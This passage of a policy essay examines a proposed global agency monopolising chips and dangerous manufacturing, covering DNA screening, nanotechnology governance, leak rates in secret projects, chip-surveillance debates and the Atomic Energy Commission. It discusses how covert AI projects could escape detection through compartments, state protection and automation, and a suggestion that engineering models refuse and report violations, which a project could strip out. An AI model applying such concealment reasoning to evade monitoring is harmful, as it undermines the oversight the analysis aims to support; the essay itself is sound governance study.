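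Owning the sites, which are spread over 80 countries, would make the agency responsible for an enormous range of ordinary products. It would also have to decide what to do about plants and laboratories too small for the convention's thresholds. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which was not a chemical company, built a nerve agent plant in the 1990s.

The agency could easily take over the 28 Schedule 1 sites, because members declare them, they are in only 24 countries, and little of the economy depends on them. But owning the finished poisons would not stop anyone from making more out of ordinary chemicals. To prevent that, the agency would need to control the ordinary chemicals too, and that part of the industry is too big to own. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants could rely on uranium because every route to a bomb required it, but chemical weapons have no such common ingredient.

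So a monopoly on chemistry as broad as Christiano's wording suggests is conceivable only if the agency takes over a large part of the world economy, and it is hard to see how such an agency would be "lite". A stricter version of the existing convention, with more inspectors and the power to send them anywhere, would give most of the benefit, though it would still have trouble with a government like Assad's.

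### DNA synthesis

The supply of synthetic DNA is a better candidate for central control. Biologists order DNA from specialist companies, which make the requested sequence and ship it. Someone with enough skill could use the same service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. A company that screens orders checks the sequence and the customer before filling them.

American policy on screening has changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to requirements tied to research funding under an executive order in 2023. The White House published the detailed rules in April 2024, but a May 2025 order required agencies to revise or replace them, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. For more than a year, it was unclear what the new rules would be.

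Meanwhile, pressure for a firm rule grew. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports on a 3 June letter to Congress calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Its supporters included the heads of major AI companies and critics of AI, two groups that rarely agree on regulation.

On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a national policy on synthetic DNA, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which is based on reporting in *Science*. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so they should all be in force by October 2027.

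The policy has large gaps. It does not cover people without federal money, though NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close that gap with existing text. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks.) Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that scientists have many other ways of altering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether the agency in charge would get the money to do its job.

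Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules might lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening even without a treaty, because they want to keep their access to the US market. That is plausible for companies that sell to American universities, but a supplier that serves only its own country has much less reason to comply.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that success by 2030 would mean more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep outsiders from knowing which suppliers might let one through. That secrecy could deter a cautious criminal, but someone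 who kept trying might eventually find a gap.

A monopoly would do better on this point, because an agency that filled every order could compare them all, while competing suppliers each see only their own. It would not need to own much else in biology to do so. The benchtop machines are the obstacle, because they move production from the supplier's building to the customer's. The agency would have to recall the machines already sold, or replace them with versions that check every job against a central list. The American policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to.

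### A nanotechnology agency proposed in 2003

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American group, had already worked out a similar scheme for machines that could make almost anything. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded it in December 2002 to prepare for molecular manufacturing, which would build products molecule by molecule with atomic precision. Phoenix expected the technology within 30 years and thought it might take only ten, according to the FAS Public Interest Report's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003).

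The central device would be a nanofactory, a machine perhaps small enough to fit on a table, which would turn simple chemicals into finished goods, including more nanofactories. Phoenix's list of risks included an unstable arms race, terrorism, microscopic spying devices, economic disruption and a black market in nanofactories. Treder was most worried that people could make weapons "covertly or in large quantity", as KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) quotes him.

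In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder proposed giving the public restricted nanofactories. A central authority would decide what the machines could make, and each machine would be sealed to keep its owner away from the parts inside. Design software would let people invent whatever they liked within safe limits, and the system could collect royalties for design owners. Phoenix and Treder thought tight restrictions would drive people to the black market, but most would have no reason to go there if legal machines were cheap and useful.

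In October 2003, Treder argued at a conference in Darmstadt for a single international administration of molecular nanotechnology, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) recounts. He and Phoenix believed that no existing body could manage both the technology's benefits and its risks. "We don't need it today," Treder said of the administration, but he thought creating it might take twenty years, and the technology might arrive sooner.

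The administration would have had to prevent disasters, protect commercial interests, and let people invent things and give them away, which are hard jobs to combine. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, argued that organisations use different codes of ethics for different kinds of resources. People who guard against loss may need force and deception, but these would ruin a merchant, and the openness suited to information that anyone can copy for free would ruin a guard. Jane Jacobs had warned in *Systems of Survival* (1992) that institutions which mix the morals of guarding and trading tend to become corrupt. A singleton-lite that both policed the world's chip supply and sold chips would run the same risk.

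Phoenix and Treder's proposal, like Christiano's, would give one body control over the means of production and leave most of life alone. The main difference is that Phoenix and Treder would have put the machines in people's homes and relied on locks, while Christiano's agency would keep the machines itself. Relying on locks is more generous but more fragile, because a nanofactory can make another nanofactory, so one person who broke the lock could supply everyone else. A stolen lithography machine can't copy itself, and its thief would still need photoresist, masks and trained staff.

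Nobody set up the administration. Nanofactories still don't exist, and the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to one appeared only in 2025. Governments had little reason to spend twenty years creating an institution for a machine that might never exist. Christiano's agency would face the same reluctance if its founders tried to start it before the dangerous technology arrived. If molecular manufacturing arrived outside the agency's control, it could undo the whole chain, because a machine that places atoms precisely might make chips without a fab.

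### How much of the link survives

A monopoly on "all powerful manufacturing and chemical synthesis" is far too broad to be workable, but a narrower one could work. It would cover advanced photoresist, mask blanks, the machines that write and inspect masks, and perhaps a few dozen other products that fabs can't easily replace. Once the agency had ASML and the leading fabs, owning the companies that make these products would add little to its size.

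It would also add only modest security. A major power already taking ten years to develop lithography could work on photoresist and mask tools at the same time, so the delays would mostly overlap. The benefit would be greater against a rival that had obtained working lithography machines but could not keep them supplied. Older fabs would be largely unaffected, since they use less demanding materials from many more suppliers.

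Weapons would need separate arrangements. The agency might reasonably run all DNA synthesis itself, but for chemicals it would have to rely on inspectors, as the OPCW does. A founder who cared only about AI could leave both out and run a much smaller agency. One who wanted protection from every destructive technology, as Christiano did in his essay, would have to accept a lot of policing outside the controlled sector.

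## Finding a parallel industry without watching everyone

Christiano thought the agency would only have to watch for groups of hundreds of criminals working together, as police forces already do. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly a secret gets out when hundreds of people share it.

### How fast a shared secret gets out

Suppose N people know about a secret project, and each of them has a probability p of exposing it in any given year, whether by talking or through carelessness. If they act independently, the chance that somebody has exposed the project within t years is

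1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ

The exponent is a number of person-years. For 300 people over five years it is 1,500. The chance of exposure within five years varies enormously with N and p:

| Insiders | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06% | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 14% | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 78% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

To catch 95% of 300-person groups within five years, the agency would need p to be about 0.002, meaning that one insider in 500 gives the project away each year. Catching every group gets harder as more of them try. With ten such groups and a p of 0.001, the agency would have only about an 8% chance of catching all ten within five years.

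Nobody knows the value of p, partly because the best-kept secrets leave no data. The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate it from three secrets that insiders exposed, using a slightly different version of the formula. Grimes wanted to show that a faked Moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have leaked long ago.

The first secret was the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, which stayed secret for about six years among a staff of 30,000. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis (25 years and up to 6,700 people). The third was bad forensic science at the FBI (six years and about 500 people). Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. That gives a p of about 0.000004 for the first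 two and 0.000245 for the third.

A secret shared by 300 people would have a 0.6% chance of exposure over five years on the low figure and a 31% chance on the high one. To keep the five-year risk at 5%, the group could include about 2,500 people on the low figure but only about 42 on the high one.

Grimes deliberately kept the low figure low to favour conspiracies. He counted everyone at the National Security Agency, although far fewer knew about the programme. If 1,000 people knew, the same method gives a p of 0.00012, thirty times higher. But his sample of three includes only secrets that came out, which biases the estimate upward. A value between 0.0001 and 0.001 seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary organisation. A 300-person project would then have between a 14% and a 78% chance of exposure in five years, so relying on exposure would be a weak way to protect a monopoly.

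A leak also has to reach someone who will act on it. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's problems, first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them.

Christiano's claim is much more plausible for a leading-edge fab, because the workforce is so large. If 20,000 people spent four years on a secret fab, the chance of exposure would be 28% even with Grimes's lowest p, and exposure would be almost certain with a p of 0.0001. Groups of a few hundred are more relevant to smaller projects, such as a hidden datacenter or a secret effort to train an AI model.

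### What lowers N and p

A group can lower p by choosing loyal people, but loyalty can fail in ways recruiters don't expect. Most of the spies who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union acted out of political conviction, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The project needed talent so badly that it couldn't be selective, and several competing agencies shared the work of catching spies. A secret AI project might have a similar problem because, as Scher and colleagues point out, its staff might be afraid of superintelligence, which would give them a reason to talk.

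The agency could also pay whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum could cover the whistleblower's family too. But governments might object that the agency was paying their citizens to betray them.

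Dividing the work into compartments lowers N, because only people who understand the work can expose it. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, and most didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. Compartments would work less well against a singleton-lite. Managers can hide a machine's purpose from the people who run it, but they can't easily hide that it is a rack of AI chips, and the chips alone would be evidence of a crime.

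State protection affects p most. A government can threaten a whistleblower's family, read the staff's messages and keep inspectors out. Reporting a criminal gang to the police may end its project, but an employee who reports a government's secret programme to that government's police will probably go to prison.

Automation lowers N directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counted the contributors that companies listed for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. With a p of 0.001, a secret project the size of GPT-4's would have a 76% chance of exposure within five years. If AI systems did most of the engineering and only 20 people remained, the chance would fall to about 10%. N would not fall to zero, because somebody would still have to build and maintain the datacenter.

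The same work suggests a partial remedy: requiring AI models that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A project could remove that behaviour from its models, but whoever removed it would be one more person who might reveal the project.

### Five secret projects

The record gives some idea of how these factors combine. The staff numbers are rough because the people in charge did not want to publish them.

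| Project | People involved | How long it went unnoticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's chemical plant | Dozens, in a cult of about 10,000 | About a year and a half | Fumes and traces in the soil |
| A.Q. Khan's nuclear sales | A few dozen, plus unwitting suppliers | Roughly a decade | Informers, then a seized ship |
| Chip smuggling into China | Often a handful per ring; total unknown | Months to years | Mainly money trails and shipping papers |
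| Iraq's enrichment programme | Thousands | About nine years | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors |
| North Korea's bomb | Thousands | Years for some parts, never for others | Satellites, inspectors and the government itself |

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest case to what Christiano had in mind, because it was a criminal group that built an industrial plant in a country with capable police. In June 1994, its members released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, and the police first suspected a local man. Within two weeks, people living near the cult's plant, in a different part of Japan, complained of fumes. In November, tests found traces of the nerve agent in soil from the site, and a newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. The police were still preparing a raid when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people.

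So evidence from the plant exposed it fairly quickly, without an informer, but the police were slow to act. One reason was that Japan had no law against making the nerve agent until the following month. The agency would have an advantage, because it could treat the mere existence of an unlicensed plant as grounds for a search.

The Khan network needed few people because a state had already developed what it sold. Abdul Qadeer Khan had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, and from the late 1980s he sold its designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. American and British intelligence had informers inside the network by about 2000 and kept watching to learn more. In 2003 they had a ship stopped on its way to Libya. The informers caught a small, careful group without watching the general public, but only after it had operated for more than ten years.

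Chip smuggling shows that a group needs little secrecy when the destination government tolerates it. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case against a ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. They named only a few defendants. At $40,000 per chip, the ring handled about 4,000 chips, well under 1% of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by then. The agency should do better because it would enforce a complete ban with much heavier penalties, but smugglers' profits would also be higher.

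### Governments that keep secrets

Christiano's claim is about criminals, and it applies much less well to states. Iraq began its secret enrichment programme in the early 1980s. International inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear site while the secret work went on in nearby buildings. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, allied planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found about twenty.

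Suppose that an average of 3,000 people at a time understood what Iraq was building over the nine years, which makes 27,000 person-years. With a p of 0.0001, the programme would have had about a 7% chance of staying secret that long, and with a p of 0.001, practically none. Either very few people understood the work, or fear kept p far below what we would expect in a free country. The discovery led to wider inspection powers, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that these apply only in countries that consent.

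In North Korea, detection worked better than enforcement. American satellites had photographed the country's reactor site in the 1980s, and in 1992 inspectors found that its declarations were inconsistent. It still tested a bomb in 2006. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that international monitors detected all six of its nuclear tests. Yet in November 2010 the government showed visiting American scientists an enrichment hall that outsiders had not publicly identified. It had built the hall inside the same heavily photographed site after expelling inspectors in 2009.

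*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concedes that a well-kept secret nuclear programme would be missing from the record, but considers it unlikely that there are many. A bomb deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so governments that succeed in building one usually want people to find out. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. This reasoning is much less reassuring for AI, because a government with a powerful secret model might gain more by using it quietly.

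Allison and Herzog describe three ways in which governments pursue a nuclear bomb. A government can hedge by building up legal civilian technology that it could later use to make weapons. It can hide its program, as Iraq did. Or it can sprint, working quickly and more or less openly in the hope of finishing before anyone stops it. A singleton-lite would rule out hedging, because no government could legally keep a fab or a large datacenter. It would also make hiding harder. But better detection would only give the agency more warning of a sprint, and stopping one would be a job for soldiers more than for inspectors.

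The defenders of Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China to track the world's AI chips, also seem to worry more about the deal breaking down openly than about secret projects. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a 2026 round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, they put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at around 50%, and the chance that a secret project would match top human experts undetected at about 10%. The 10% is a loose guess. *Additional Research for Plan A* says the team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

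An agency would also need to consider who does the spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services instead of finding them itself. Those services are good at finding violations because rival governments have spent decades funding them. An agency that grew strong enough to make them unnecessary would have to build a similar secret service of its own.

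Technology may shift the balance between hiding and finding. Allison and Herzog model this balance as a concealment score minus a detection score, which they set at 20 and 50 today. Commercial progress raises the concealment score along a smooth S-shaped curve, as language models take over work that used to need skilled staff. Detection improves in jumps, because governments tend to invest in it only after a crisis such as the discovery in Iraq. The scores are assumptions, so they can't show when hiding would become easier than finding, but the agency should improve its methods before the first big failure.

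### When the project is only research

A secret fab is large and a secret datacenter fairly large, but a secret research group may be tiny. Scher reports an estimate that about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But a hidden group would need far more chips to tell which of its ideas would work in a large model.

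Since the machines are hard to find, Scher lists 28 ways to check on AI researchers or limit what they can do. He thinks tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to the most advanced AI, or tens of millions if the definition includes every software engineer. Some of the measures are ordinary, such as search warrants, interviews and auditors stationed inside companies. Others are more intrusive, including monitoring software on work computers, lie detectors and sting operations that offer researchers an illegal job to see who accepts. US intelligence agencies already require their staff to take lie-detector tests, but scientists have not found the tests reliable for screening.

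Closely watching 30,000 people would be unpleasant for them, but far less intrusive than watching everyone. Governments treat people with access to nuclear secrets in a similar way. Watching 30 million would be very different, and the agency might gradually come to do so as training a dangerous model became easier. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research soon. Monitoring them raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but they are easy to copy.

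A ban would also shrink the problem, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher informally guesses that outlawing research on the most advanced AI would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Even 1% could be dangerous if a government paid for it, but the remaining freelance researchers would probably make slow progress.

### Bostrom's universal surveillance

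If small groups could do enough damage, looking for large projects would no longer protect anyone. Bostrom examined that situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a great deal of industry, so they were not a black ball. If people could have made them at home from common materials, civilisation might not have lasted long after 1945.

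The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". He meant a world with three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
2. No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems.
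3. People have a wide range of motives, so a few would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true. He considered four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective policing, or creating effective global government. To show what the policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmitted continuously. Software would look for suspicious behaviour and alert human officers, who could send help or the police. He estimated that this would cost roughly 1% of the world's output. He also warned that the same system could entrench a tyranny.

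A singleton-lite combines a restriction on technology with limited global government to avoid the freedom tags. It can work only for black balls that depend on the controlled sector. If people could make a devastating weapon from kitchen supplies, guarding every fab on Earth would not prevent it, though the agency's own computers might help with defence.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* questions whether governments should respond to such a hypothesis by steering technology. In one reader's summary, the essay argues that people are bad at predicting what a technology will do, that dangerous technologies can also protect against other dangers, and that those in charge have motives besides improving the world. The reader agreed with all of this but still thought people could often be fairly confident whether a particular technology would raise or lower the risk. A singleton-lite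 needs only this more modest confidence, but about a whole industry.

### The 2026 dispute over chip rules

Plan A's publication in July 2026 started an argument about how much surveillance chip controls would involve. Critics called the plan Orwellian. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied by comparing chip controls to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and hardly anybody feels oppressed.

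Alexander estimated that Plan A would take the chip industry from an average level of regulation to a heavier one than about 95% of American industries. He conceded that the plan would restrict some freedoms. Companies could no longer release new open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run), and governments might have to tax or limit consumer computers if production grew very fast. He also argued that people already accept more intrusive rules without noticing. Banks monitor ordinary payments, and OpenAI staff have debated whether to report users to the police for what they typed into a chatbot.

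His comparison works for licensing, which Plan A proposes, but it fits a singleton-lite less well. Doctors can prescribe Xanax, whereas nobody outside the agency could own a powerful computer, which is closer to how governments treat cocaine. Alexander listed drug cartels and police breaking into homes without warning among the results of banning cocaine. Regulators of medicines can also tolerate a steady trickle of illegal pills, while the agency could tolerate a trickle of chips only if nobody could collect enough to build a powerful computer.

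*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more detailed objection about what the government could read. Plan A would install taps in datacenters through which governments could physically access everything people send to AI systems, and the paper argues that this would make surveillance technically trivial. The plan promises that some consumer services would keep no records, but its limits would reserve only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services with a full privacy guarantee, compared with 100 billion for services with no guarantee. About one millionth of the computing power would therefore be fully private, in a world where nearly all business and politics ran on AI.

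One of the plan's authors answered that the plan could still work with much more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. He admitted that the two governments might begin with Plan A and later drop the privacy rules, but argued that the alternatives were worse on this point. Another participant was unconvinced, arguing that every plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version that doesn't, and that the governments carrying out the plan would have every reason to choose that version.

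Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that governments were responsible for more of history's horrors than companies were, and that Plan A's inspections would detect cheating on the deal but not abuse by the governments running it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the US government can already see inside datacenters if it wants to, take over a company under emergency laws or block the release of a model. It adds that under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would be able to see much of what the US government sees now.

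These powers do already exist, but a government that seizes a company has to do it in public and may have to defend it in court, while it can quietly use a tap that is already in place. A better argument for Plan A is that it would spread power among several governments and about ten companies. That argument doesn't apply to a singleton-lite, where one agency would hold the power. The agency would own the datacenters, so it could read whatever people did on them without installing taps. It might never need to look inside anyone's home, because people would do their private business on its machines.

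AI chips are also harder than uranium to monitor without invading people's privacy. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track the fuel without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips are useful for almost everything, and nobody has found a technical way to detect the dangerous uses while keeping all the others private. Draconian controls on chips might therefore cause another catastrophe, a permanent authoritarian state, especially if governments introduced them while democracy was already declining.

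A proper comparison would have to include that danger, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that the risk is zero. Suppose controls cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 4% but added a 3% risk of permanent tyranny. They would be worth having if the tyranny was less than twice as bad as the catastrophe. Some people think such a tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it might involve vast suffering with no end. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

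Many of the people in this dispute disagree less about liberty than about how AI will develop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Buterin would side with the plan's critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its supporters if he were sure superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Because he isn't sure of either, he suggested that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear.

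Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already rushed past many things they once called red lines. Waiting for warning signs would also make a singleton-lite harder to set up, because other people might already own the dangerous machines by then.

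## Keeping everyone else supplied

An agency that took over every fab would also have to supply the fabs' customers. In 2016, Christiano's critics thought the idea failed on this point. One critic listed what a 1950 cutoff would take away, including modern transport and most medicine, and predicted that medical progress would slow and the economy would stagnate. The defenders replied that the cutoff would be later than 1950, and that regulated firms and laboratories could still use powerful computers.

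A later date saves the things people already have, provided the agency runs its factories well. Failures in supply can do a lot of damage. In 2021 a shortage of chips, many of them cheap and old-fashioned, stopped carmakers from building at least seven million vehicles. Even with a later date, people would lose what they would have invented after it. Hardly anyone would notice that loss, because they wouldn't know which drugs, for example, had gone undiscovered. How much invention survives depends on how outsiders get to use the agency's machines.

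### One hospital, four arrangements

Suppose a hospital has 200,000 old lung scans and wants to train an AI model on them to find tumours earlier. The job might keep eight H100 chips busy for two weeks. Renting them at about $3 an hour each would cost roughly $8,000. At the generous rate of 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per chip per day, the job would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, just over the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval.

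The agency could sell only finished products. A hospital would buy a scanner with a tumour detector built in, and would have to tell the agency little more than its address. But the agency's designers would decide what the detector looked for. If the hospital's patients had an unusual disease, its doctors would have to persuade the agency to design a detector for it.

Renting out computing leaves much more room for outsiders' ideas. The hospital would send its scans to an agency datacenter and train whatever it liked there, up to some limit. It could remove the patients' names, but the agency could still look at the scans and the method. If the hospital may take the trained model home, the agency loses control of one more model. If the model has to stay at the datacenter, the hospital pays the agency every time it reads a scan, and can't read any when the connection fails.

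A commenter in another online discussion proposed a stricter version, in which an international agency would hold most of the world's computing power and vet every AI experiment before running it. The commenter disliked so much centralisation but saw no alternative, and expected armed forces to refuse. The hospital would then have to explain its idea before testing it, and a three-month review would take about six times as long as the training.

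The workload depends on how many people have to apply. More than a billion people now use AI. If one in 10,000 of them submitted a project each year, and each project took a reviewer one day, the agency would need about 450 reviewers. If one in a hundred did, it would need 45,000. Case-by-case approval therefore looks manageable for the largest jobs but not for ordinary use.

Finally, the agency could license the hospital to own eight chips and send inspectors. The scans would stay in the building, but the inspectors would need a way to check what the chips were doing. This arrangement is the most comfortable for users and the hardest to call a monopoly. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so eight chips in each would make 48,000. Together, these chips could pass the treaty's prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in under five hours, although the slow connections between hospitals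 would make that much harder.

| | Who decides | What users reveal | Prices | Invention | Monopoly left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products | The agency's designers | Very little | The agency sets them | Mostly inside the agency | Nearly all |
| Rented computing | Users, within limits | Data and methods, unless the agency can't look | The agency sets them | Broad, for jobs below the limit | Most, less if models leave |
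| Project approval | Reviewers | Plans as well as data | Delay may cost more than the fee | Slower, and worst for odd ideas | Most |
| Licensed operators | Operators, under the licence | Records, to inspectors | Operators compete | Closest to today's | Little beyond the power to license |

An agency that wanted to keep its monopoly would probably do best to sell ordinary chips in finished products, rent out most computing, and review only the biggest jobs. Its customers would give up a good deal of privacy.

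### The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly

The US government ran a monopoly of this kind inside a market economy after the Second World War. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Its first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had led the consultants who drafted that year's plan for international control of atomic energy.

The Commission owned all the fissile material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could sustain a chain reaction. It also owned the plants that made this material, except research facilities too slow to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Anyone who already held such material lost title to it and received compensation. Private companies could mine uranium but needed a licence to pass it on.

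All data about making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was restricted by default until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, and had to report such inventions to the Commission.

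Yet the same law listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims, and required the Commission to refuse licences that would help a private monopoly grow. The Commission also left most of the work to business. Monsanto ran the Oak Ridge reactor in Tennessee until a Union Carbide subsidiary took over in 1948. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report*, the programme probably relied on private contractors more than any other federal programme did.

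Hospitals benefited first. The Oak Ridge reactor produced radioisotopes, radioactive variants of ordinary elements, which doctors use to treat disease and researchers use to trace chemicals through the body. A package of carbon-14 left Oak Ridge for a cancer hospital in St. Louis on 2 August 1946, the day after President Truman signed the Act, as Bizzell (1965) recalls in *Use of Isotopes in Industry*.

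Applicants had to describe their research and their safety equipment, and agree to publish their results. They could not pass the material to anyone else without permission. At first the Commission rationed supplies, giving priority to small samples for basic research, but by late 1947 it was making enough of the important isotopes to end rationing. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Fourth Semiannual Report* (1948), the Commission approved 1,700 of the 1,742 applications it received in two years, or 98%. It sent 3,136 shipments to 236 American institutions, including 54 hospitals and medical organisations.

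Prices covered only the direct cost of production, and three isotopes were free for cancer research. The Commission could afford this because it had built its reactors for other purposes. Prices could fall abruptly when it invested in new equipment. Time magazine reported that a new purification plant at Oak Ridge cut the price of caesium-137 from $14 a curie (a unit of radioactivity) to between $1 and $2, and that of cerium-144 from $1,000 to about the same.

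Approval was harder when researchers wanted to give isotopes to people. ACHRE's *The AEC Assumes Responsibility for Radioisotope Distribution*, part of a federal inquiry into radiation experiments, describes a four-member subcommittee that did most of its reviewing by post. In one case, three members approved a study of children's blood volume and the Commission allocated the material. The fourth member's reply arrived afterward and led the subcommittee to reconsider. Three of the four then rejected the application and asked for a smaller dose and a better reason for using children.

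The reviewers looked mainly at radiation doses and much less at consent. At a state school in Massachusetts, researchers got permission to give a dying ten-year-old fifty times the dose of radioactive calcium allowed for their other subjects. An earlier letter that didn't mention radioactivity had asked parents whether they objected to the research, and the researchers took silence as agreement. An agency that reviewed computing projects for one kind of danger could easily approve a project that was harmful in another way.

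The Commission gradually made fewer decisions itself. From 1951 it gave approved institutions general authorisations, which let them order some isotopes for a year on a single application. It later extended these authorisations to certain routine uses in patients. Its research director wanted isotopes to become "as nearly as possible ordinary items of commerce in the technical world".

The Atomic Energy Commission encouraged private firms to make chemicals containing isotopes, and planned to stop making them itself once those firms could meet demand. In 1951 it also let two companies, one of them Tracerlab of Boston, study commercial isotope production at their own expense (*Radioisotopes*, Physics Today, 1951). According to ACHRE, the Commission had once threatened to cut off all of Tracerlab's isotopes over one unreviewed human study, which would have put the company out of business.

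### How Congress opened it up

Nuclear power took longer to reach the public. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), the United States put virtually all its atomic resources into defence between 1946 and 1952, and uranium was too scarce for civilian power reactors. By 1954 the country had enough uranium, but the 1946 law still prevented companies from owning reactors, and secrecy made it hard for them to judge whether they wanted one.

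The monopoly was also losing its purpose. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article, argues that its thermonuclear test in August 1953 made extreme secrecy obsolete. President Eisenhower saw American nuclear knowledge as a "wasting asset" because other countries would soon have their own. He also wanted private companies to pay for some of the development.

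Republicans in Congress had long favoured private ownership. Many Democrats objected that the government would be giving away technology that taxpayers had paid for. After more than six months of argument and one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history, Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954. Companies could now own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel. The Commission offered to lend fuel to the companies and charge only for what they burned.

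Companies were hesitant to build power reactors. The Commission's first invitation drew four proposals, and two of the applicants wanted the government to own the project. In 1957 Congress had to add $500 million of accident cover for each reactor on top of private insurance. Holl and colleagues write that more help from the Commission would have led to another government project, while less would have left it with little say in how the industry developed.

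Ten years later, the U.S. Congress's *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) allowed private ownership of fuel but left the Commission's power to regulate the material intact. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the change the most significant in atomic energy law since 1954. The government kept the enrichment plants, which could turn uranium into bomb material. From 1969 power companies could bring their own uranium to those plants and pay to have it enriched.

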